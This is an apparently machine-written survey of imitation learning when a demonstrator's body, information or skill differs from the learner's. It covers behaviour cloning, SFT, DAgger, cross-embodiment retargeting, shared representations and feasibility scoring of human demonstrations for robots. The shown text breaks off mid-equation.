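# Imitation when the demonstrator's knowledge or abilities differ from the learner's

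## Imitation learning and the ways a demonstrator can differ from a learner

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or model, the learner, learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator can be a person, a robot or another model. The approach suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify, such as folding a shirt. Hardly anyone could write down the joint angles that would make two robot arms fold one. Most methods assume that the demonstrator and learner have the same body, see the same things, know the same facts and are equally capable. In practice they often differ, and a learner that copies faithfully can then fail or pick up unintended habits.

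In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 531.7 hours of demonstrations by having operators steer two-armed robots through household chores with virtual-reality equipment. Thirty times a second, they recorded the robot's camera images and joint sensor readings, along with the command sent to the joints. They then trained a neural network to output nearly the same commands when it receives the same images.

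A chatbot learns by imitation too. A person writes a good answer to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", and training adjusts the language model until it gives that answer a high probability. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as standard practice.

### Behaviour cloning and its loss

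In both cases, the learner acquires a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. The robot's observation consists of images and joint readings, and its action is a joint command. The chatbot's observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy from demonstrations. The policy learns to predict which action the demonstrator took given an observation. An early success was ALVINN, a self-driving system that Dean Pomerleau built in 1988. As Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) recount in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Pomerleau collected pairs of camera images and steering angles and trained a network to predict the angle from the image. The network had a single hidden layer of five units, and ALVINN drove across North America.

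Suppose there are $n$ recordings of $T$ steps each, and let $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ be the observation and the demonstrator's action at step $t$ of recording $i$. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i).$$

The loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions. An action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and one with a probability of 1 adds nothing. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability it can, whether or not those actions were good.

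Joint commands can take any value in a range, so robot builders often train the network to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated commands. Osa and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the demonstrated commands if the errors follow a bell curve. Xu and colleagues use flow matching, which also trains the network to reproduce the operator's recorded movements, but by turning random noise into them.

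SFT is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out the translation: the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the effect of an action is to append that token to the text. For a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y$, the loss becomes

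$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $t$. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it gives the whole answer a probability of 0.36, and the loss is minus the logarithm of 0.36, about 1.02. Making the answer likely and making each token likely are the same job.

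The loss gives every token equal weight. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, points out that a token of filler reasoning therefore counts as much as a token of the action itself. The written answer is also only one of many acceptable ones. *RASFT* (2026) raises this problem in mathematical reasoning, where the loss pulls the model towards the expert's particular solution even if the model already has a sound one of its own.

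### Errors that accumulate between identical agents

Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness even when the demonstrator and learner are identical. The training data contain only situations that the demonstrator got into. A good driver's recordings, for example, contain few images of a car halfway onto the verge. A small mistake may therefore put the learner in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the training data.

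Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts on its own. This is because the policy has a chance $\varepsilon$ of erring at each of the $T$ steps, and one error can lead to errors at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. For example, a program that steers five times a second makes 300 decisions a minute. At one error per thousand decisions, it would make 0.3 mistakes a minute if each mistake were isolated, but 90 in the worst case.

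Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the situations the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a bad turn ends in a fall. With behaviour cloning, extra laps from the human expert did not help, because the laps were all alike and hardly ever showed a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

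Robot builders still rely on the idea. In the clothes-folding experiment of Xu and colleagues, success rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. They also let a different version of the policy, which succeeded 58% of the time, fold clothes while a person stood by to take over whenever it failed. Three rounds of training on those corrections raised its success rate to 74%, then 82%, then 93%. Because the two series started from different policies, they do not show exactly how much a correction helps compared with another demonstration, but the plateau would be expected if the remaining failures lay in situations that demonstrators never enter. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar takeover scheme for a folding robot that had already trained on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations.

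Researchers disagree somewhat about how often errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that with the logarithmic loss above, and when the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, as in robot control, errors can in the worst case grow exponentially with task length, even if the system damps disturbances and the demonstrator is smooth and simple. However, Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error on a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time keeps the error down.

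The proof of Foster and colleagues depends on a condition they call realizability, which requires that the learner be able to express the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues drop this condition and construct cases in which a close copy of the demonstrator is available to the learner, but training with the logarithmic loss selects a different policy whose distance from the demonstrator grows with sequence length. A mismatch between demonstrator and learner can therefore cause errors to accumulate where theory would otherwise rule that out.

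DAgger gives the learner the demonstrator's action in more situations, which helps only if the learner can carry out that action, has the information to choose it, and would do well to take it. It cannot repair the mismatch between demonstrator and learner.

### What the method takes for granted

The loss compares actions, but people who train robots want an outcome, such as a folded shirt. Between the two lies the body. Osa and colleagues make the dependence explicit by writing the probability of a whole recording $\tau$ as a product:

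$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $P$ is the physics, which determines where an action by a given body leads from a given state. If the demonstrator and learner have the same body and start from the same states, dividing the demonstrator's product by the learner's cancels every physics factor and leaves only the policies. Lowering the behaviour-cloning loss then brings the learner's whole course of behaviour closer to the demonstrator's. If their bodies differ, the physics factors remain, and a learner with a perfect loss can end up in entirely different states.

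The same formula assumes that the demonstrator and the learner see the same state $s_t$. Realizability is the further assumption that the learner's network can express what the demonstrator does. A missing fact is a subtler case, because a large network could store the fact but has not done so when fine-tuning begins.

The physics factor is trivial for language models because appending a token to a text has the same effect whoever chose the token. Differences in body are therefore mostly a problem in robotics, while differences in information, knowledge and skill cause problems in both fields.

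### Where demonstrator and learner part ways

A demonstrator's body may differ from the learner's. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot with a low speed limit, which cannot copy a faster robot however much data it gets. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a motion one arm performs easily may be impossible for an arm of a different shape. Even two robots of the same make can differ, Burnwal and colleagues add, if one has a low battery or carries a heavier load. Roboticists call the search for a matching movement the correspondence problem. Xu and colleagues largely avoided it by having people drive the robot itself, so the recordings were already in the robot's joint commands.

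**Hidden information.** Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot sees no reason for the detour and learns to make it even when no obstacle is there. Information that the demonstrator has but the learner will lack when it acts is called privileged information. The learner's closest possible imitation is an average of the demonstrator's actions over the situations it cannot tell apart.

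Privileged information is easy to overlook in an experiment. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what would happen next. The learner had only features of the screen image and a record of its last few moves. At best, it travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The learner was also very simple, a set of linear classifiers, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the information it lacked.

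A demonstrator may know facts that the learner doesn't. Suppose a user asks when a small village school opened, and the person writing the training answer looks it up and types "1887". Even if the model never produces this date, however often it is asked, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still raises the probability of "1887". The model therefore practices stating a date without the source that the writer had.

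A learner can have the same information as the demonstrator but lack the skill to do what the demonstrator does. The usual case is distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models do not consistently benefit from a strong model's long chains of reasoning, and can do better with shorter ones from a weaker teacher.

**A learner that exceeds its demonstrator.** Imitation can also hold a learner back. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) says that a model that imitates can at best become as good as its demonstrator. This is right as a description of what the loss rewards. If a tired writer makes a mistake in a sum that the model would have got right, the model lowers its loss by moving towards the mistake. Robots have a similar problem. Their sensors can be faster and more accurate than a person's, and Osa and colleagues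 warn that someone who guides a robot's arm by hand, without seeing what the robot observes, may teach it a poor grasp.

### Which differences telling can cure

A difference in information has a remedy that a difference in body or skill lacks: give the learner the information. The cleanest illustration is a training set-up in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026), where one language model serves as both teacher and learner. The teacher's copy receives some extra context $c$, such as a verified answer to the problem; the learner's copy does not. Their probabilities for the next token are

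$$\pi(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The weights are identical, so $c$ accounts for the entire difference, and adding $c$ to the learner's prompt removes it. A better sensor would do the same for the robot and the obstacle. Supplying the missing information also works for the village school, but only one question at a time, because someone has to find the right page and paste it in.

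In principle, a learner can be given the information that only the demonstrator had, but that information is usually unavailable when the learner is put to use. Nobody has the verified answer when a real user asks a new question, for example. Differences in ability can't be fixed this way even in principle. Telling a slow robot how fast the demonstrator moved does not make its motors stronger. A small model with a strong model's solution in its prompt can repeat that solution, but may be no better at the next problem. In those cases, something other than the learner's input has to change. For example, developers can slow the demonstrated movement before the robot trains on it, or take the worked solutions from a weaker teacher.

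## Mapping movements onto a different body

A robot can wave back at a person even if its arm has a different number of joints. Anyone watching will see that the two movements match, but it is harder to define what makes them match. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define the correspondence problem roughly as finding actions for the learner's own body that take it, from a starting point corresponding to the demonstrator's, through a corresponding series of subgoals.

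Their formal version uses two sets of pairs. One links states of the demonstrator to states of the learner, and the other links the demonstrator's sequences of actions to the learner's. They pair sequences because one body may need several movements to do what another does in one. The two sets fit together if paired actions that start from paired states always end in paired states. Let $s_i$ and $a_i$ be the demonstrator's state and action sequence at subgoal $i$, and let $s'_i$ and $a'_i$ be the learner's. The learner tries to make the sum

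$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((s_i,a_i),\,(s'_i,a'_i)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $d$ measures how badly the two sides match and $k$ is the number of subgoals.

The choice of $d$ determines what the learner copies. If $d$ ignores states, only the movements count, as in mimicry. If $d$ ignores actions, the learner may reach the same states by any means it has. With $k = 1$, only the end result counts. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of these. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe dolphins that imitated human trainers by raising their tails when the trainers raised their legs. This pairing seems sensible to a human observer, but others are possible.

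Sometimes no exact match exists. In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) treated chess pieces as bodies with different abilities. A queen moves across the board, and a bishop or knight starting from the same square tries to follow. If the queen moves one square sideways, the bishop cannot reach the queen's new square, because a bishop stays on squares of one colour. It can only get close, and what counts as close again depends on $d$.

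### Reaching for a mug with a shorter arm

Suppose a person's upper arm and forearm are each 0.35 m long, and the person reaches for a mug 0.6 m from the shoulder. The robot's two arm segments are each 0.25 m long, and its shoulder is in the same place. If an arm has two equal segments of length $l$ and its elbow bends by an angle $\beta$ away from straight, the distance from shoulder to hand is

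$$r = 2l\cos(\beta/2).$$

The person's elbow bends by about 62°, since 0.7 × cos 31° is 0.6. There are at least three things the robot could copy:

- **The joint angles.** With its elbow at 62°, the robot's hand gets to 0.5 × cos 31°, or 0.43 m, and stops 17 cm short of the mug.
- **The position of the hand.** The robot would need a cosine of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which no angle has. Its reach ends at 0.5 m.
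- **The position of the hand relative to the mug.** This works if the robot's base can move at least 0.1 m towards the mug. If it moves 0.17 m, even the person's joint angles are right.

Someone therefore has to choose what to copy, and the right choice depends on the task. In a dance, the joint angles matter and the missing 17 cm may not, but to pick up a mug, the hand has to reach it. Osa and colleagues point out that recordings also contain movements unrelated to the task. A learner that copies joint angles will copy those movements too.

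### Recording a demonstration and transferring it

Before a robot with a different body can use a demonstration, someone has to record it and then convert the recording into movements for the robot. How much work the conversion takes depends on how the demonstration was recorded. In *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009) sort the ways of gathering examples along a range from teleoperation to imitation. In teleoperation, which Xu and colleagues used for household chores, a person steers the robot itself, so nothing needs converting.

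A person can also guide the robot's arm through the task by hand. Calinon (2019) notes that this keeps the movement within the robot's abilities, but that the person isn't really doing the task and can control only a few joints at once. That is a serious limit for robot hands, which can have a dozen joints. Videos of people using their own hands avoid this limit and are much easier to get, but the movements in them still have to be fully converted to fit the robot's body.

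### Retargeting

The most direct method is retargeting, which turns one body's recorded movement into movement another body can perform. Retargeting from a video of a person takes three steps.

1. **Pose estimation.** A program works out the position of the person's joints in each frame. *GALA* (2026), a paper on training robots with several kinds of hand, uses a program called WiLoR, which fits a standard 3D model of a human hand to every image. If the demonstrator is a robot, its joint sensors already supply the pose.
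2. **Matching key points.** An optimiser looks for a pose of the learner that puts chosen points on its body, such as the finger pads, close to the matching points on the demonstrator, without bending any joint past its limit.
3. **Inverse kinematics.** This means finding the joint angles that put the hand in a wanted position. For the two-segment arm, the answer is $\beta = 2\arccos(r/2l)$. The robot bends its elbow by 74° to reach a point 0.4 m away, and beyond 0.5 m there is no solution. Arms with more joints often have many solutions.

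Software can do the last two steps together by searching over joint angles directly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, do this to transfer demonstrations between a two-finger gripper and hands with more fingers. They place points $p_i$ on the demonstrator's finger pads and record the direction $n_i$ in which the surface faces at each point. The learner's points and directions are $p'_j$ and $n'_j$. The mismatch is

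$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_j\big(\|p_i-p'_j\|-\lambda\, n_i\cdot n'_j\big)+\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{j}\min_i\big(\|p'_j-p_i\|-\lambda\, n'_j\cdot n_i\big).$$

The first sum pairs each of the demonstrator's $N$ points with its best counterpart on the learner, and the second does the reverse for the learner's $N'$ points. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of paired surfaces facing the same way. For each frame, gradient descent adjusts the learner's joint angles to reduce $D$ plus a penalty for angles out of range. It starts from the previous frame's solution, which keeps the movement smooth.

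The directions were essential for grasping. Using the transferred movements, four simulated robots picked up a cube in 65% of attempts with the direction term and 2% without it. Leaving the term out made almost no difference when opening a drawer.

Wu and colleagues recorded demonstrations on a Franka arm with a gripper and transferred them to 16 simulated robots, combining four arms with four hands. Averaged over the 16, replaying the transferred movements opened a drawer in 94% of attempts, picked up a cube in 59% and stacked cubes in 28%. They also used a real arm to test policies trained on transferred demonstrations, with ten trials for each of six tasks. These policies succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 85% for policies that ran on the hand used in the demonstrations.

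The drop from drawers to stacked cubes points to the main weakness of retargeting: it transfers only geometry. Video and joint angles don't show how hard the demonstrator's fingers pressed, and $D$ contains nothing about force. Fingers have nearly the same coordinates whether they rest against a cup or grip it firmly. In the real trials, fingers slipped off drawer handles and flower stems slipped out of the gripper, though the flower task was hard even without a transfer (four successes in ten, against two with it). In simulation, a three-fingered hand almost never stacked cubes, because its joints forced it to hold them by the fingertips instead of the pads. Wu and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors so that the policy can react when something slips.

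Their demonstrators were also robots, with exactly known joint angles. With a human demonstrator, errors from pose estimation would come on top.

### Editing the images

Even when a movement is retargeted well, a policy trained on images of one robot may fail on another simply because the second looks different. *UniLatent* (2026) measures this effect using three simulated arms that each have seven joints and a two-finger gripper. All three accept the same commands, which specify where the point between the fingertips should go, so the actions need no conversion. Policies trained on 300 demonstrations by a Franka arm succeeded in 80% to 97% of attempts on the Franka, but in 0% to 5% on the other two arms, an xArm and a Sawyer.

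Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem with policies that perceive the scene as a cloud of 3D points. The policies had a zero success rate on every simulated task unless the researchers deleted the old robot's points from the training data and inserted points from a model of the new one.

The equivalent for ordinary images is to paint the learner into the demonstrator's video. A 2024 method called RoVi-Aug cuts the demonstrator out of each frame and uses an image generator to draw the learner with its hand in the same pose. *UniLatent* includes a test of this method on real robots, with an xArm as the demonstrator and a Franka as the learner. A policy trained first on the edited videos and then on ten Franka demonstrations per task succeeded in 23 of 30 trials. A policy trained only on the Franka demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 30.

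The edited videos clearly help, but the image generator distorted the robot's links in difficult poses. Another method, which masks out the robot, also removed the areas where the gripper touched the object, which are probably the areas a grasping policy needs most.

When the demonstrator is a person, much more of the image has to change. TrajSkill, the system in *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (Tang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), generates an entirely new video instead. It measures how each part of the human video moves from frame to frame, then follows the paths of a small number of points, mostly where there is a lot of motion. A video generator uses these paths, a picture of the robot in its starting position and a description of the task to produce a video of the robot making the same motion. A policy then turns this video into commands.

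The paths carry over to a robot because they contain nothing about the shape of the hand. They are also two-dimensional and contain little information about depth or grip. Tang and colleagues show generated videos of the robot following the path of a human demonstrator's hand. In a separate test on 49 simulated tasks with a Sawyer arm, TrajSkill succeeded in 44.7% of attempts, compared with 38.3% for the best earlier policy, a relative improvement of 16.7%, as given in the paper's abstract. That test measures how well the whole system controls a robot, and doesn't isolate how much is lost between the human hand and the robot.

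### Sharing a representation

An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, which the policy uses instead of raw pixels. Developers can train the encoder to produce similar features for images of two different robots, instead of making the robots look alike to a viewer.

*UniLatent* does this with simulated pairs of images. For about 100,000 hand positions, inverse kinematics finds joint angles for both robots, and a simulator renders each robot in the same scene from the same camera. The learner's encoder $E_L$ stays fixed, while training adjusts the demonstrator's encoder $E_D$ to reduce

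$$\|E_D(o_D)-E_L(o_L)\|^2,$$

where $o_D$ and $o_L$ are the two images in a pair. The policy then trains on the demonstrator's recordings as encoded by $E_D$ and runs on the learner with $E_L$.

With no demonstrations from the learner, this gave an average success rate of 76.0% over three simulated tasks on the xArm and the Sawyer. A policy that used the same aligned encoder, but trained on its features after a decoder had turned them back into pictures of the learner, averaged 44.5%. The two policies did equally well at closing a box with the xArm. The gap was largest for putting a cup in a bowl, where success on the xArm was 65% with features and 15% with pictures. The decoded pictures often had errors around the wrist, the gripper and the object, which would matter most in a task like that.

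The real Franka robot succeeded in 27 of 30 trials with the aligned features and 23 of 30 with image editing. This difference could easily be due to chance. The simulated results are much stronger evidence because they include 100 attempts for each task and robot.

Performance also depends on which poses are paired. When the pairs covered the workspace without favouring poses that occur in manipulation, success at closing the box fell from 93% to 60% on the xArm and from 81% to 32% on the Sawyer.

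It is harder to pose a human hand and a robot hand identically in a simulator. *LACE* (Jang, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labelled body parts to give a human thumb and a robot thumb similar features whatever their pose. It starts from DINOv3, a widely used image encoder. Using DINOv3 to match a point on a human hand to the most similar point on a robot hand, or the reverse, gave an average error of 87 pixels, compared with 35 between two human hands. Training on labelled human images and 100 frames from a single robot demonstration reduced the human–robot error to 19 pixels.

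Jang and colleagues then trained policies to pick up a toy dinosaur using 200 human demonstrations and no robot ones. The robot succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with the adapted encoder and in 1 of 20 with the original. However, the policy only had to locate the hand and the toy in the image, because preprogrammed movements did the grasping. The result shows that the robot can find its own hand after training on human ones, but leaves open whether it could learn finger movements this way.

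**Shared actions.** *GALA* targets those finger movements. It represents every hand or gripper as a cloud of 1,024 surface points, recorded at the start and end of a short interval. An encoder compresses the change between the two clouds into a few entries from a fixed codebook that all the bodies share. A decoder then reconstructs the final cloud from the initial cloud and the code. Because the decoder already has the initial shape, the code only needs to describe how the hand moved. The robot's policy learns to predict these codes alongside its actual commands, which come from a separate output layer for each body.

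In simulation, *GALA* tested a humanoid robot on 24 tabletop tasks. A policy trained only on that robot's data succeeded in 55.7% of attempts. Training on data from human hands, two kinds of robot hand and a gripper raised this to 68.3%. With codes from UniVLA, an earlier method that uses only images, the same change in data raised success from 48.0% to 53.6%. So GALA's codes seem to help the policy learn more from other bodies' data. On a real five-fingered hand, the policy succeeded in 75.5% of trials over four tasks.

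It is less clear whether the codes mean the same thing for different bodies. *GALA* tests this by matching the code for one body's grasp, hold or release to the most similar code from another body. The two codes represented the same kind of motion 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a more detailed record of finger movement.

### Copying future states instead of actions

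In the mug example, the robot could succeed by moving its hand to the mug in its own way. *Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The learner watches a video of another robot but doesn't receive that robot's actions. It predicts what its own camera should see a moment later if the task is going well, then plans actions to bring that about.

Demo-JEPA combines a goal predictor with a world model. The goal predictor takes the learner's current image and two frames of the demonstration, one slightly later than the other, and outputs the features of the image the learner should see next. The world model predicts how the learner's own actions will change the features of its camera image. A planner samples many action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and keeps sampling around the best ones. It moves on to the next part of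 the demonstration only when the learner has come close enough to the current goal, so a slower robot doesn't fall behind.

He and colleagues transferred tasks from a Sawyer arm to a Franka arm in simulation, and from a UR5e arm to a Franka in reality. They compared Demo-JEPA with VPP, a policy that uses features from a video-prediction model, and XSkill, which matches videos to a shared set of skills. These are the average success rates in simulation, with 30 attempts per task:

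| Tasks | Demo-JEPA | VPP | XSkill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen with the learner's actions | 31% | 47% | 39% |
| Seen only as paired videos | 45% | 28% | 17% |
| Unseen | 36% | 4% | 3% |

Demo-JEPA did worse than VPP and XSkill on familiar tasks but much better on new ones. The pattern was similar on real robots, where Demo-JEPA scored 25% on unseen tasks, compared with 0% for VPP and 5% for XSkill. On the middle group of tasks, however, VPP nearly matched Demo-JEPA (53% against 55%).

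When the planner aimed for the features of the demonstrator's future images without translating them, it failed on every task, so a goal seen on one body is not necessarily usable by another. When the planner received the true future features for the learner's own body, which nobody would have in practice, it succeeded in only 42% of attempts on unseen simulated tasks. Demo-JEPA came close to that, at 36%, so most of its remaining failures probably come from the world model and the planning. He and colleagues also name the world model as the main limit on tasks that need precision.

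The goal predictor has to learn its translation from videos of both robots doing the same thing at the same time. In simulation, He and colleagues made these pairs by retargeting the path of one robot's hand to the other. The system doesn't retarget when it runs, but its training depended on retargeting. This was feasible for two robot arms with grippers but would be harder for a person and a robot.

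Copying goals also gives up some control over how the robot does the task. Alissandrakis and colleagues give the example of a robot painter that could copy each brush stroke or aim only for an evenly covered wall. If only the wall's coverage matters, throwing a bucket of paint at it is acceptable, so they also require the windows and carpet to stay clean. Demo-JEPA reduces this risk by following many intermediate states instead of only the last one. But its goals come from camera images, which show force no better than the recordings used in retargeting.

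### What each approach needs

The success rates above come from different tasks and robots, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In practice, the choice depends largely on what data and models a developer has.

| Source | What carries over | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Hand and arm movements | 3D models of both robots and the demonstrator's joint angles |
| Tang and colleagues | Paths of moving points in a video | Robot videos and robot actions, but no human–robot pairs |
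| *UniLatent* | Appearance | 3D models of both robots, about 100,000 rendered pairs and, on real robots, ten learner demonstrations per task |
| Jang and colleagues | Appearance | Labelled parts on human and robot hands, and actions that both can share |
| *GALA* | Changes in hand shape | Estimated human hand poses, 3D robot models and recorded actions from the learner |
| He and colleagues | Future states | Time-matched videos of both robots and thousands of recordings of the learner's own actions |

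Retargeting needs the least data and is a reasonable first choice when accurate models exist and the task involves little contact. Aligning features is a good option when two robots can already use the same commands and differ mainly in appearance. Demo-JEPA's approach makes most sense when the learner has plenty of its own experience and must follow demonstrations of new tasks.

All of these methods assume that the learner's body can do the task. *UniLatent* acknowledges that demonstrations beyond the learner's reach may need a different path. If the robot with the 0.5 m arm is bolted to the floor, no encoder or planner will get its hand to a mug 0.6 m away, so its developers have to alter that demonstration or leave it out.

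## Which human demonstrations help a robot

A person can pick up a plate by sliding their fingers under the rim, but a robot with a two-finger gripper may do better to push the plate across the table. Even if a camera records the person's hand accurately and retargeting turns its path into gripper positions, the gripper may not fit under the plate. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and also measures how common such problems are. When a robot arm replayed human demonstrations of household tasks, such as hanging a mug on a rack, about half of them failed.

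In some of these demonstrations, people grasped a plate or a frying pan from the side, which the robot could not do. Demonstrations can also exceed a robot's speed or reach. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) found that people tracing a circle often moved faster than the robot could, and people inserting a peg often moved outside its workspace.

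Training on such demonstrations can be worse than leaving them out. The robot learns to attempt movements it cannot perform, and a failed attempt can cause further errors that accumulate. Pace and colleagues found that policies trained on a simple mixture of human and robot demonstrations copied the side grasps. One of these policies, based on an earlier method called Point Policy, did worse than a policy trained on five robot demonstrations alone.

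### Scoring demonstrations for feasibility

A developer can check whether a robot is able to follow a demonstration before training on it. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, proposed a way to do this automatically:

1. Let the learner move at random in a simulator, and record its states and actions.
2. Train a network, called an inverse dynamics model, to predict which action takes the learner from one state to another. If no action does, the network should output the closest one.
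3. Put the learner in the demonstration's starting state. At each step, apply the action that the network predicts for reaching the demonstrator's next state.
4. Measure the average distance $F$ between the learner's path and the demonstrator's.

The feasibility score is 1 if $F$ is below a lower limit $d_{\min}$ and 0 if it is above an upper limit $d_{\max}$. In between, it is

$$w_f = 1-\frac{F-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}.$$

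If the limits are 1 cm and 5 cm, for example, a demonstration scores 0.75 when the learner's path is 2 cm from the demonstrator's on average. The lower limit allows for the network's errors, which build up even when the demonstration is feasible.

A feasible demonstration can still earn a low reward. Cao and Sadigh therefore multiply the feasibility score $w_f$ by a second score, which compares the demonstration's total reward with the best reward from a similar starting point. During training, they sample from each demonstration in proportion to this product.

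The test used a robot arm with seven joints and the same arm with only three joints free. The task was to carry an object past an obstacle. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 1% were good ones by the three-joint arm, 49.5% were poor ones by the three-joint arm, and 49.5% were good ones by the seven-joint arm. The three-joint arm earned more reward with the combined score than with either score alone, both in simulation and in reality.

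The method needs a simulator or a robot that can try out actions, and it works mainly by removing data. A follow-up, *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021), acknowledges that filtering out infeasible demonstrations does not solve the problem of learning from nearly feasible ones.

### Showing the score to the demonstrator

Instead of discarding a demonstration, a developer can ask for a better one. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, gave demonstrators a handheld device with two fingers like the robot's gripper, and tracked it with cameras. An inverse dynamics model infers the robot command $\tilde a_t$ that would best move the gripper from its pose $p_t$ to the next one, $p_{t+1}$. A forward dynamics model $f$ then predicts where that command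 would actually take it. The score for each step is

$$w_t=\exp\left(-\frac{|f(p_t,\tilde a_t)-p_{t+1}|}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the person moves too fast, even the best command leaves the robot short of $p_{t+1}$, and the score drops. With $\sigma = 0.15$, as in the experiment, a gap of 0.01 in the model's units gives a score of 0.80, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.11. After each demonstration, a screen shows the path coloured by score. The score also multiplies the training loss at each step, so less feasible steps have less effect on training.

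Four participants demonstrated how to insert a pipette into a vial, 50 times with the screen and 50 times without it. Policies trained with neither feedback nor weighting succeeded in 46.7% of attempts on average. Weighting alone raised this to 62.5%, feedback alone to 85%, and both together to 93.3%. The researchers had told participants the robot's range and speed in advance, so they were free to adjust from the start, but apparently most could not judge feasibility without feedback. One participant was an exception, with demonstrations that led to 86.7% success with neither aid.

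In the 2026 experiment, Takahashi and colleagues added a handle that vibrates during infeasible movements. Fifteen participants first gave demonstrations without feedback and then with one of three kinds, five people per kind. The trained policies had these success rates:

| Feedback | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Coloured path | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
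| Both | 90% | 88% |

Vibration helped more with circle tracing, probably because people could slow down immediately. The coloured path helped more with the peg, which requires precise positioning. Everyone gave demonstrations without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because feasibility stayed low throughout the 50 demonstrations without feedback in the 2025 experiment.

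This version also drops steps that score below 0.7, and entire demonstrations with ten or more such steps in a row. When policies trained on only the first half of the demonstrations given with both kinds of feedback, dropping this data raised the success rate from 32% to 76% with the peg and from 36% to 64% with the circle. It made almost no difference when policies trained on all the demonstrations, probably because participants had adapted to the robot by the second half, leaving little to remove.

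The feedback shows which part of a movement is infeasible, but people have to work out how to fix it. The score also doesn't account for the opening and closing of the gripper, and feedback doesn't help with existing videos.

### Using human movements as a rough guide

An infeasible demonstration can still show which object to pick up and where to take it. X-Diffusion, the method of Pace and colleagues, keeps this information while discarding the details of how the person moved. It works with diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. To train one, developers add noise to a recorded movement $A^0$ in many small steps,

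$$A^{k+1}=\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,A^k+\sqrt{\beta_k}\,\varepsilon,$$

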